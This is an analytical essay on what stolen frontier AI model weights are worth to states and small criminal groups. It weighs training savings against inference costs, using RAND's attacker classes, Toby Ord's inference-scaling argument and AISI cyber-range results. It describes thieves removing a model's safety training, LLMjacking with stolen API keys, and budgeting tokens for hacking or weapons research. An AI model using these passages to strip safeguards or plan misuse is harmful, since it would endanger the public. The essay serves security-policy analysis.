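# What stolen frontier AI model weights are worth to states and to small groups

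## What a thief of model weights gets and what he must still pay for

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. By 2023, training already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading systems. The thief must still pay for chips, electricity and people who know how to run the model, and some of these costs recur with every question put to it. A government with large data centres could therefore get much more use from the same stolen file than a criminal gang with a rented server.

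### From weights to an answer

During training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and three English words make about four tokens.

Running the finished model is called inference. The user's text goes in as tokens, and the chips carry it through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights serve as multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again for the token after that. Each new token costs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, so to a first approximation:

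cost of a task = number of tokens × cost per token

Developers train a reasoning model to write out long working before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and backing up when it fails. Someone has to pay for the tokens in that working, just as for the tokens in the answer. A simple factual question may take a few hundred tokens, while a hard programming problem may take hundreds of thousands. Running the model many times and keeping the best attempt multiplies the count. A task's inference budget is the tokens, money or chip time a user uses on it, and a model can do some things only when that budget is large.

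Developers also differ in what they do with their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers publish theirs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. (Open source means that the source code is public, and some models are both open-weight and open source.) A thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best open-weight model he could have downloaded for free. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in roughly the same position as a thief who has just stolen one, because both have the weights but must still arrange everything else needed to use them.

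### What the file holds and what it lacks

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its day, take up terabytes of storage. An outgoing transfer of that size is easier to notice during the theft, but the size hardly matters once the thief has the weights.

The stolen file also carries the model's safety training, which makes it refuse some requests. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove that behaviour, and that further training or compression can weaken a model's protections while preserving its performance on tasks. Open-weight models also often come without the monitoring and guardrails that a provider of a closed model runs on its own servers. The two companies present this as a burden on honest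 businesses, which must build the controls themselves. For a thief, the lack of controls is most of the attraction, because nobody monitors his queries or can close his account.

A thief may also lack the architecture and the serving software. The architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, may sit in a separate file, but it is small enough for an engineer to carry out in his head, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. The serving software spreads a model across many chips and keeps them busy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, treats the methods behind such software as secrets in their own right. One example is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that they need less memory. A thief without the developer's version of these methods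 can still run the model, but he will probably pay more per token than the developer does.

The same study lists scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search, run code or work through a task in stages. Public scaffolding fills part of this gap. How much the rest matters depends on how closely the developer tuned the model and its tools to each other.

The stolen copy also lacks any improvements the developer makes after the theft. Sella Nevo of RAND said in an interview that whether stolen weights soon lose their value depends on what the thief wants. In a competition between countries, the next generation of models matters, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where he would have been. Someone who wants to do a single terrible thing does not care that a better model came out a few months later.

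Finally, the weights don't give a thief the know-how to build a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the immediate, deployable capability that weights provide from the know-how needed to build frontier AI. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. The distinction is a little blurred, because the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

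Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief with the weights can extract value with no further investment in research and development. That is fair for research, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. They do consider the thief's resources when they discuss stolen know-how, saying that a training recipe is worth something only to an actor with the compute (the chips and the time on them), data and engineers to use it. They conclude that the threat from stolen know-how varies more between thieves than the threat from stolen weights. This contrast rests partly on the assumption that almost anyone can afford to run a stolen model, which RAND had stated explicitly two years earlier.

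### The premise of 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on the subject, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It explains that weights deserve protection ahead of a developer's other assets because they are the product of all the expensive inputs: thousands of years of processor time for OpenAI's GPT-4, a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data, and the developer's unpublished methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

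Nevo and his co-authors, however, named only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, the architecture and the compute for inference. They put the compute at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (They also give the price as $0.0065 per word, which by their own ratio of words to tokens must mean per thousand words.) In the interview, Nevo, the report's lead author, called the compute "negligible".

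At about $5 per million tokens of output, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. A 500-word answer costs a third of a cent, and ten thousand scam emails of 150 words each cost about ten dollars. For a thief with plans like these, stealing the weights is the hard part, and everything afterward costs little.

RAND's argument is weak where it moves from a price per token to a claim about abuse in general. That step works only if the harmful task takes few tokens, and reasoning models, which came into wide use after the report appeared, put that in doubt. At RAND's price, one attempt at a task that needs ten million tokens costs $50, and a thousand attempts cost $50,000. If the most dangerous uses are like this, the stolen weights are worth less to a thief with few chips. The premise of cheap inference is best read as a view of 2024, reasonable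 for the models available then.

Many criminals in 2026 avoid paying for inference by using other people's keys and cloud accounts to access models, a practice known as LLMjacking. "Running a model always costs someone money", the security firm Symantec says in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case from Google's researchers in which one thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs.

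That works out at a little under $2 a call, and $2 would buy 400,000 tokens at RAND's price. The case shows that at high volume the bill is large enough for criminals to organise a trade around making someone else pay it. It does not show that RAND had the unit cost wrong, because the victim paid retail prices, which a thief running his own copy would not. The volume was also not one gang's own use, since the stolen key fed a service that resold access to subscribers.

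### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts possible thieves by what it calls operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. It describes an operation for each class, and the class covers operations that are roughly as capable as that one or less capable.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
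| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
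| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

OC3 covers well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. OC4 covers many of the leading state-sponsored groups, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that should stop an attacker in the class with the same number.

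These classes rank skill at stealing. They don't measure what a thief can do with the weights, although the numbers look like a general scale of power. RAND asked its experts to score 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed. An attack succeeded if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights. The experts did not score the attacker's chances of running the model afterwards, and the budgets in the table cover only the operation itself. RAND wanted to work out which defences a developer needs, so the thief's data centres were not relevant.

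RAND's operational capacity (OC) categories are a poor guide to what a theft is worth, because attackers in the same category can have very different amounts of computing power. OC3 includes both a resentful researcher, who may own nothing more powerful than a laptop, and an industrial espionage group whose client may run thousands of chips. Higher up, RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, which suggests a capable thief but doesn't show how many AI chips the country has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that someone who can't exploit stolen know-how might sell it to a better-resourced actor, and a file of weights is at least as easy to hand over.

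### The record of leaks and thefts

Two models from large developers are known to have leaked. A language model from Meta leaked onto the internet in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of researchers, identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. In October 2026 Reuters reported that few cases were known.

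A possible addition came a month later from Fireworks AI, a California company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers but makes no frontier models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators attributed it to a financially motivated criminal group, which took billing information and access credentials. In the second, on 24 October, an intruder came in through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and accessed datasets and "other AI-related data". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) also reported the second breach.

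Reports conflict on whether that data included weights. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised material in its statement of 9 November, and connects them with the second breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentions "partially created" models but ties them to the first breach. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises an earlier bulletin on the first incident, in which Fireworks said it had found no evidence that anyone reached models. The company may have learned more as it investigated, or one of the news accounts may have mixed up the breaches.

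None of these accounts identifies the weights. Fireworks sells developers access to open models, so the stolen weights may well be customers' adapted versions of models anyone can download. If so, the criminals stole weights worth far less than those of a closed frontier model.

A second case from the same autumn involves a frontier developer but no known theft of weights. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven. An audio recorder could capture plans and know-how, but not a weights file of several terabytes.

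The shortness of this list is weak evidence about thefts by states, but probably stronger evidence about thefts by criminals. Most of the advanced intruders that RAND studied stayed hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Criminals have to sell, publish or extort to profit from a theft, so their thefts tend to surface. Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to a count by the security firm Wiz cited by Infobae. In several of these incidents the intruders went after keys to AI models, and a working key would let them run a model on someone else's chips.

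## How costly inference changes the value of stolen weights

RAND's premise that inference is cheap becomes weaker as tasks get longer. If each task needs a hundred times as many tokens, running the model costs a thief a hundred times as much, and stealing the weights does not reduce that cost. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, based an argument about security on this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He wrote it in February 2025, five months after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1.

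### The argument of February 2025

Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ord starts from press reports that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Meanwhile, o1 did better on a hard mathematics test when OpenAI let it use more compute per problem. Ord considers what would happen if developers put most of their additional compute over the next few years into answering requests.

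Suppose, he writes, that training compute levels off at roughly GPT-4's level while the inference compute behind each answer grows by a factor of 100. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. The thief would still pay for inference in full. For a thief who ran the model on a scale close to that of the leading commercial models, inference would make up most of the costs and far exceed the avoided training bill.

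Because the cost of training falls fourfold each year, a run that cost $78 million, the figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $20 million a year later and $1.2 million after three years. A government that can train its own copy for $1.2 million has little reason to risk a spy. But the cost of a replacement limits what the weights are worth only to those who could train one, which takes data and skilled engineers as well as chips. A criminal gang can't train a replacement, so the falling cost of training is a poor guide to what the weights are worth to it.

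In an interview later that year with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord called the new arrangement "bring your own compute". Developers used to put a vast amount of computation into training the weights, and anyone who obtained the file got the benefit. If most of the computation happens when the model runs, the file matters less, both to someone using an open-weight model and to a spy who has stolen a closed one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described two extremes. If 99% of all the compute goes into training, whoever has the weights gets the benefit of nearly all of it, but if 99% goes into use, they have to supply almost all of it themselves. Ord agreed, but said he had written the paper in a week and wouldn't want to tell people what to do based on it.

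An appendix to the paper sets out the accounting. Ord approximates the compute used over a model's whole life as

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens of training data, d the number of questions people ask the model and I the number of tokens it generates for each. Post-training means the later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The formula omits constant factors to keep the structure clear. A thief avoids the computation in the first two terms but still needs that in the last, dNI, to run the model.

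Ord roughly estimates that a model of GPT-4's class has a trillion weights, is trained on ten trillion tokens and uses a thousand tokens per answer. On those figures, total inference compute exceeds pre-training compute after about ten billion questions. At a hundred thousand tokens per answer, it does so after about a hundred million.

A model with more weights costs more to run. Developers who scale up pre-training in the standard way increase the weights and the data by the same factor. By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in pre-training. If the developer gets that improvement from pre-training, the model grows about fivefold and each token costs the thief about five times as much. If the developer gets it from longer reasoning, each task costs the thief a hundred times as much. The thief gets the same ability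 either way, but with longer reasoning, whoever runs the model pays most of the cost of the improvement.

### The October revision

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, published a new version as a technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), after extensive feedback but without formal peer review. The report keeps the hundredfold rise in inference but moves the plateau in training up to about the level of GPT-5. The heading of the passage on theft, formerly "Reducing the value of securing model weights", now begins with "Somewhat". The passage itself is hardly milder, since Ord still finds theft "much less appealing" and the economic benefit of free weights relatively small. He has removed the remark about training becoming four times cheaper each year.

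Ord also warns that some thieves don't need to run a model at scale. Someone seeking the information needed to get chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on only a small number of tasks and can use a lot of inference on each, so more models would be good enough for that purpose. Ord repeats this caveat in his passage on open-weight models.

The February paper has no such warning in either place. Ord wrote there only that open-weight models could become less dangerous. The idea behind the warning appears elsewhere in the paper, in a discussion of laws that single out models by their training compute. Ord noted that someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks and suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model. The appendix gives the extreme case of a user with a single question, who could let the model generate trillions of tokens before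 the total compute changed much. Ord didn't connect this idea to theft until October.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, which took place between the two versions, Ord wondered whether people with plenty of compute could boost the performance of small open-weight models, which would make proliferation worse. But he pointed out that people with that much compute could have trained their own model anyway, and called the matter "a little bit unclear".

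### Two opposite conclusions about small thieves

Costly inference could also make stolen weights less dangerous. A terrorist group that steals a frontier model may lack the money and hardware to get much output from it. Fewer groups could then run the model at full strength, which lowers the chance that a reckless one does. If a state steals the model, the advantage goes to whichever country has more chips and electricity to run it. Some people who write about AI safety had reached these conclusions by January 2025, a month before Ord's first version. They also saw a drawback, which is that a developer that relies on long reasoning can get by with a smaller model, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out of a data centre.

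On this view, expensive inference protects against small groups that steal weights. Ord's October warning implies that it may help them, because a thief with few tasks can afford to spend heavily on each. Both sides agree that inference is becoming more important and that someone has to pay for it, but they disagree about how much output an attack takes. Those who find expensive inference reassuring assume that a terrorist needs a lot of output or can't afford even a little, while Ord's warning depends on him needing only a few very good answers and being able to pay for them. Neither side estimates how many tokens an attack would require.

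Some round numbers show how much depends on the thief. In this illustration, the cost of training the model is 100.

| Thief | Training cost avoided | Inference cost paid | Share of total cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale user | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Large-scale user after a hundredfold rise | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Small user | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Small user after a hundredfold rise | 100 | 10 | 91% |

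When inference costs rise, a large user's saving from stealing the weights falls from half the total cost to 1%, as Ord argues. A small user still avoids nearly all of the total cost after the same rise. Ord's conclusion about "relatively little economic benefit" therefore holds only if the thief runs the model at scale.

The percentages understate the theft's value to the large user and overstate it for the small one. The theft saves the large user a training cost of 100 both before and after the rise in inference costs, so it is worth no less in money even though the user's other spending has grown. The small user's 91% is a saving on training a frontier model, which no gang was going to do anyway. The rise matters to the small user because its own bill has gone from 0.1 to 10, which it may not be able to afford.

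### Depth and scale

A hundredfold rise in inference can mean that each task takes a hundred times as many tokens (depth) or that the thief does a hundred times as many tasks (scale). In Ord's formula these are separate quantities, I and d, but the cost depends only on their product, so the total cost doesn't show which has grown. The difference matters a great deal for misuse, because a fraudster sending personalised messages to a million people needs scale and very little depth, while a group looking for one serious flaw in a piece of software may need depth and almost no scale.

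The number of tasks that a thief can pay for is

tasks affordable = budget ÷ (price per token × tokens per task)

The table applies the formula to three budgets at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. The formula and the table are illustrations, not estimates of what a stolen model costs to run.

| Inference budget | 1 million tokens per task ($20) | 100 million tokens per task ($2,000) | 10 billion tokens per task ($200,000) |
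|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 500 tasks | 5 tasks | None |
| $1 million | 50,000 tasks | 500 tasks | 5 tasks |
| $1 billion | 50 million tasks | 500,000 tasks | 5,000 tasks |

A thief with $1 billion to spend on inference can do 100,000 times as many tasks as one with $10,000, as long as the smaller budget covers at least one task. Within that range, using more inference per task cuts the number of tasks each can do by the same proportion, so it does little to change the balance between them. Once a single task costs more than $10,000, the poorer thief can do none, while the richer one can still do thousands.

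At the assumed price, $10,000 buys 500 million tokens. The October warning is right about capabilities that need fewer tokens than that, and the comforting view of small thieves is right about the rest. A small group could easily afford a harmful task that takes 100 million tokens if it needs to do it only once.

A ten-thousandfold difference in depth is large but plausible. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He told 80,000 Hours that the preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. A high token count can therefore reflect an inefficient method as well as a hard task, and a later model may do the same task in far fewer tokens.

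The dividing line also moves as prices fall. Wiblin suggested in the interview that the cost of running a given model drops by a little less than a factor of ten each year. At a full factor of ten, a $200,000 task would fit a $10,000 budget after about 16 months. If costs fell fourfold a year, it would take a little over two years. Someone who has stolen the weights can wait, provided he still wants the result by then and no free model has caught up. Ord cautioned that costs will eventually stop falling and that nobody knows at what level, so some tasks could stay unaffordable for much longer.

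A state that owns its data centres is more likely to run short of chips than money, so the number of tasks it can run per day depends on how many tokens those chips can produce. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if each copy needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A state could still run tens of thousands of copies, rather than millions.

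A thief can at least spread inference across small groups of servers rented in different places. Training works best inside one data centre because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data, but inference is easier to split between sites, especially when the extra inference consists of many separate attempts at the same problem. In the interview, Ord compares this approach to giving one project to ten employees and keeping the best report.

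Picking the best report requires a person or program that can tell which one is best. In both versions of his paper, Ord writes that extra inference helps most where people can verify a solution objectively, as in some kinds of mathematics and programming. That makes chemical and biological weapons an awkward example for his warning. A hacker can run an attack program against a copy of the target, see at once whether it works, and automate the check. A group with instructions for growing a pathogen can't test them without a laboratory, and it can't find out which set is right by having the model make more attempts. Ord also expects inference to help with methodical work that takes people a long time, which might include some of the planning for such a weapon. Even so, his warning seems to fit attacks on software better.

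### The gain over the substitute

The affordability formula gives the number of tasks that a thief can do with the stolen model. He could have done some of them without stealing anything. His substitute is the best model or access he could have had otherwise, which for a gang may be an open-weight model and for a state may be a model of its own. For a given inference budget,

value of the theft = value of what he can do with the stolen model − value of what he can do with the substitute

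From this he must still subtract the cost and risk of the theft itself.

Suppose an open-weight model can do everything the stolen model can but needs ten times as many tokens, at the same price per token. A task that costs $20 on the stolen model then costs $200 on the open one. The theft saves $180 for a criminal who needs the task done once, which is too little to justify breaking into an AI company. A state that wants it done 50 million times would pay $1 billion with the stolen model and $10 billion with the open one, so the theft is worth $9 billion to it.

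If the task takes a hundred times as many tokens, it costs $2,000 on the stolen model and $20,000 on the open one. The thief with $10,000 can do it five times with the stolen weights and not at all without them. So the theft gives a small thief a new ability only when his budget falls between the two prices. With less than $2,000 he can't afford the task even on the stolen model, and with more than $20,000 he could have done it on the open one, at greater expense.

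If heavy inference brings more models up to a dangerous level, some of those models will be free to download. That raises the risk of misuse, but it makes stealing a closed model less necessary. Ord's October warning therefore does not show that frontier weights become more valuable to small groups, and they could well become less valuable.

Ord notes that many methods of adding inference reach a plateau, beyond which more compute doesn't improve the result. If an open-weight model plateaus below the level a task requires, extra inference can't substitute for the stolen weights, and they are the thief's only route. The value of stolen weights to small groups therefore depends heavily on how often this happens with dangerous tasks.

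For large users, the same arithmetic counts against Ord's main conclusion. He values the weights at the training cost they save, but someone with an enormous inference bill also cares how many tokens the model needs to finish the job. A better model can save that user more on inference than it cost to train. The tenfold gap in the example is invented and may be too large, but with a gap of only 10%, the state would still save $100 million on its $1 billion of inference, more than the reported cost of training GPT-4. The saving grows with the bill, so a shift towards costly inference can make good weights more valuable to a state. Ord partly conceded this when he told 80,000 Hours that the latest weights keep some advantage, because their developer has trained the model to stay on topic for longer.

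### Has training levelled off?

Ord presents the plateau in training as a scenario, and he had reasons to take it seriously. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and then its growth seemed to slow. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but in the 80,000 Hours interview Ord said the company launched it quietly and soon announced its retirement. The October report adds xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, as for pre-training. Ord saw no significant improvement in its performance, though he called this evidence inconclusive.

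Better figures became available in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks the total down. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, up from $1.02 billion, but fell from at most 44% of the total to at most 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, up from at least $1.20 billion.

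Spending on making models and using them in-house grew about fivefold in a year, while spending on serving customers little more than doubled. This is close to the opposite of the February scenario. It also fits poorly with Ord's remark that inference for users apparently takes more compute than training on commercial frontier systems, although he was describing a single model's lifetime and the prospectus covers six months of the whole company's activity.

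On these figures, a thief who ran Anthropic's models at the scale its paying customers use them would pay about $2.4 billion for half a year's inference. His savings are harder to estimate because the $5.93 billion includes failed experiments, work on models not yet released and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If only a quarter of it went into the models that customers were using, the theft would save him about 38% of the combined cost of developing and running them. The quarter is a guess, but the true share would have to be far smaller to bring the saving down to the 1% in the worked example.

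The figures have other limits. They are in dollars, and they do not separate pre-training from other research, so pre-training could have levelled off while other kinds of training grew. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic had less compute than its customers wanted, which limited spending on serving them. A fast-growing company also pays for its next models before it earns anything from them, which raises research's share of spending.

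Even so, the prospectus weakens the argument about states. If developers spend more every year on making their models, a thief who can run them at scale saves more every year by stealing them. The argument about small thieves hardly depends on the plateau, because a gang with $10,000 can't afford a task that costs $200,000, whether the developer spent $100 million or $10 billion on training.

Some of the growth may also reflect a use of inference that Ord treats separately. A developer can run a model at length during training, then teach a new version to give the same answers with less computation. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. A neural network guided a search through possible moves, and DeepMind trained the network to choose the moves the search had found without searching. It repeated this cycle more than a thousand times. The finished program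 had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Ord reports that without search the network still reached 3,055, the standard of a professional. A thief who took the network's weights would have had professional play at almost no running cost, because DeepMind had already run the searches during training.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the full procedure had perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, but developers already use a simpler, related method. They let a model write long reasoning on problems with known answers, reward the attempts that succeed and adjust the weights accordingly. They pay for that inference once, however many people later use the model, and a thief who copies the weights gets whatever the model learned from it.

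## How much ability lies in the weights and how much in long reasoning

Ord's conclusion that costly inference makes weights less worth stealing holds only if a model's ability depends heavily on its inference budget. If a frontier model did nearly as well on a small budget as on a large one, a thief would get almost all of its ability with the file. Researchers can test this by running one model at several budgets. If its results improve greatly as the budget grows, the thief needs many chips to get that ability. They can also run several models at one budget and compare their results. A large gap between the models means that the ability comes with the weights.

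A model can show both effects, and in 2026 the leading models mostly did. The main experiments compare closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic with each other, but a gang without stolen weights would usually use an open-weight model. The measured gaps are therefore only a rough guide to what a gang would gain from stolen weights.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's systems. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with some access to the network, faces no defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so success doesn't show that it could take over a well-defended company's systems.

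AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that month, averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs, making it the first model to finish any. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, chance could explain the improvement from three to six. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on AISI's second practice network, which no model had completed before.

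With the same token budget, whether a model finished The Last Ones depended on its weights. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a thief would have needed both the right weights and at least that many tokens.

AISI's findings differ on whether still more tokens would have helped. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. In June, AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the newer version levelled off within that budget, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. Levelling off meant that results rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models compared, also levelled off, but at a low level. The other three were still improving.

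### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

AISI has more data on shorter exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, it worked with the security company Irregular and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate:

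success rate ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Doubling the token budget from 25 million to 50 million therefore helps about as much as doubling it from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

Ability did depend on the budget here, but the runs were cheap. They cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so $10,000 would pay for more than 160 of even the most expensive runs. AISI counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and rereading costs less than writing new text. A small group that had the model could afford the long reasoning on tasks like these.

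AISI also calculates a time horizon for each model, which is how long human experts need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

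The comparison between models at one budget is just as striking. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months later, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of the exercises that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, with the same budget. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. Even so, better weights seem to have achieved more in seven months than a twentyfold budget did for any single model in these figures. (AISI's two-hour figure for the best models at this budget comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so it can fall well below the longest tasks that one of them solves.)

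Newer models also gain more from each increase in inference budget. Models learn to use long reasoning well during training, so a thief gets that ability with the weights. It is therefore misleading to divide a model's ability into one share from the weights and another from inference. A richer thief gains more from better weights because he can pay for more inference.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the newer models with older ones on six sets of tasks, five of them outside hacking. The newer models solved more tasks in all six sets and were more reliable in five, but needed fewer tokens in only four. This suggests that better weights would more often let a thief solve new tasks than solve the old ones with fewer tokens.

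In software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round figures rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, on which a task 40 times as long takes at most about 40 times as many tokens, so the billions may be too high. But if the pattern holds, an attack that would take a person weeks could cost a thief far more than the exercises AISI has priced.

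### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

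GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved 2 of the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This result alone is weak evidence of a difference, because a model that could solve 3% of such problems would still fail all 68 about one time in eight.

Repeated attempts make the evidence much stronger. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, Astra solved one of its two problems 6 times out of 6 and the other 4 times out of 4, always for less than $300. Each of the other four models had failed on both problems on a $300 budget. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A smaller token budget is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Sol, because its tokens cost about half as much as Astra's. The difference came from the weights or from how well the model worked with Epoch AI's software.

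A larger budget also helped. Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, some with more money and a different setup, and it solved three more problems. The cheapest solution to each cost $363, $405 and $617, all above the original limit. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

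Most of the extra spending produced no proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and no successes. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Adamczewski and Bloom used Sol's instead. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so its failed attempts in the original run had cost $545 to $572 each. The paper counts only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's actual prices. The overspend makes the failures more informative, since nearly twice the intended budget wasn't enough, although Astra might have paced itself differently if it had been given the correct prices.

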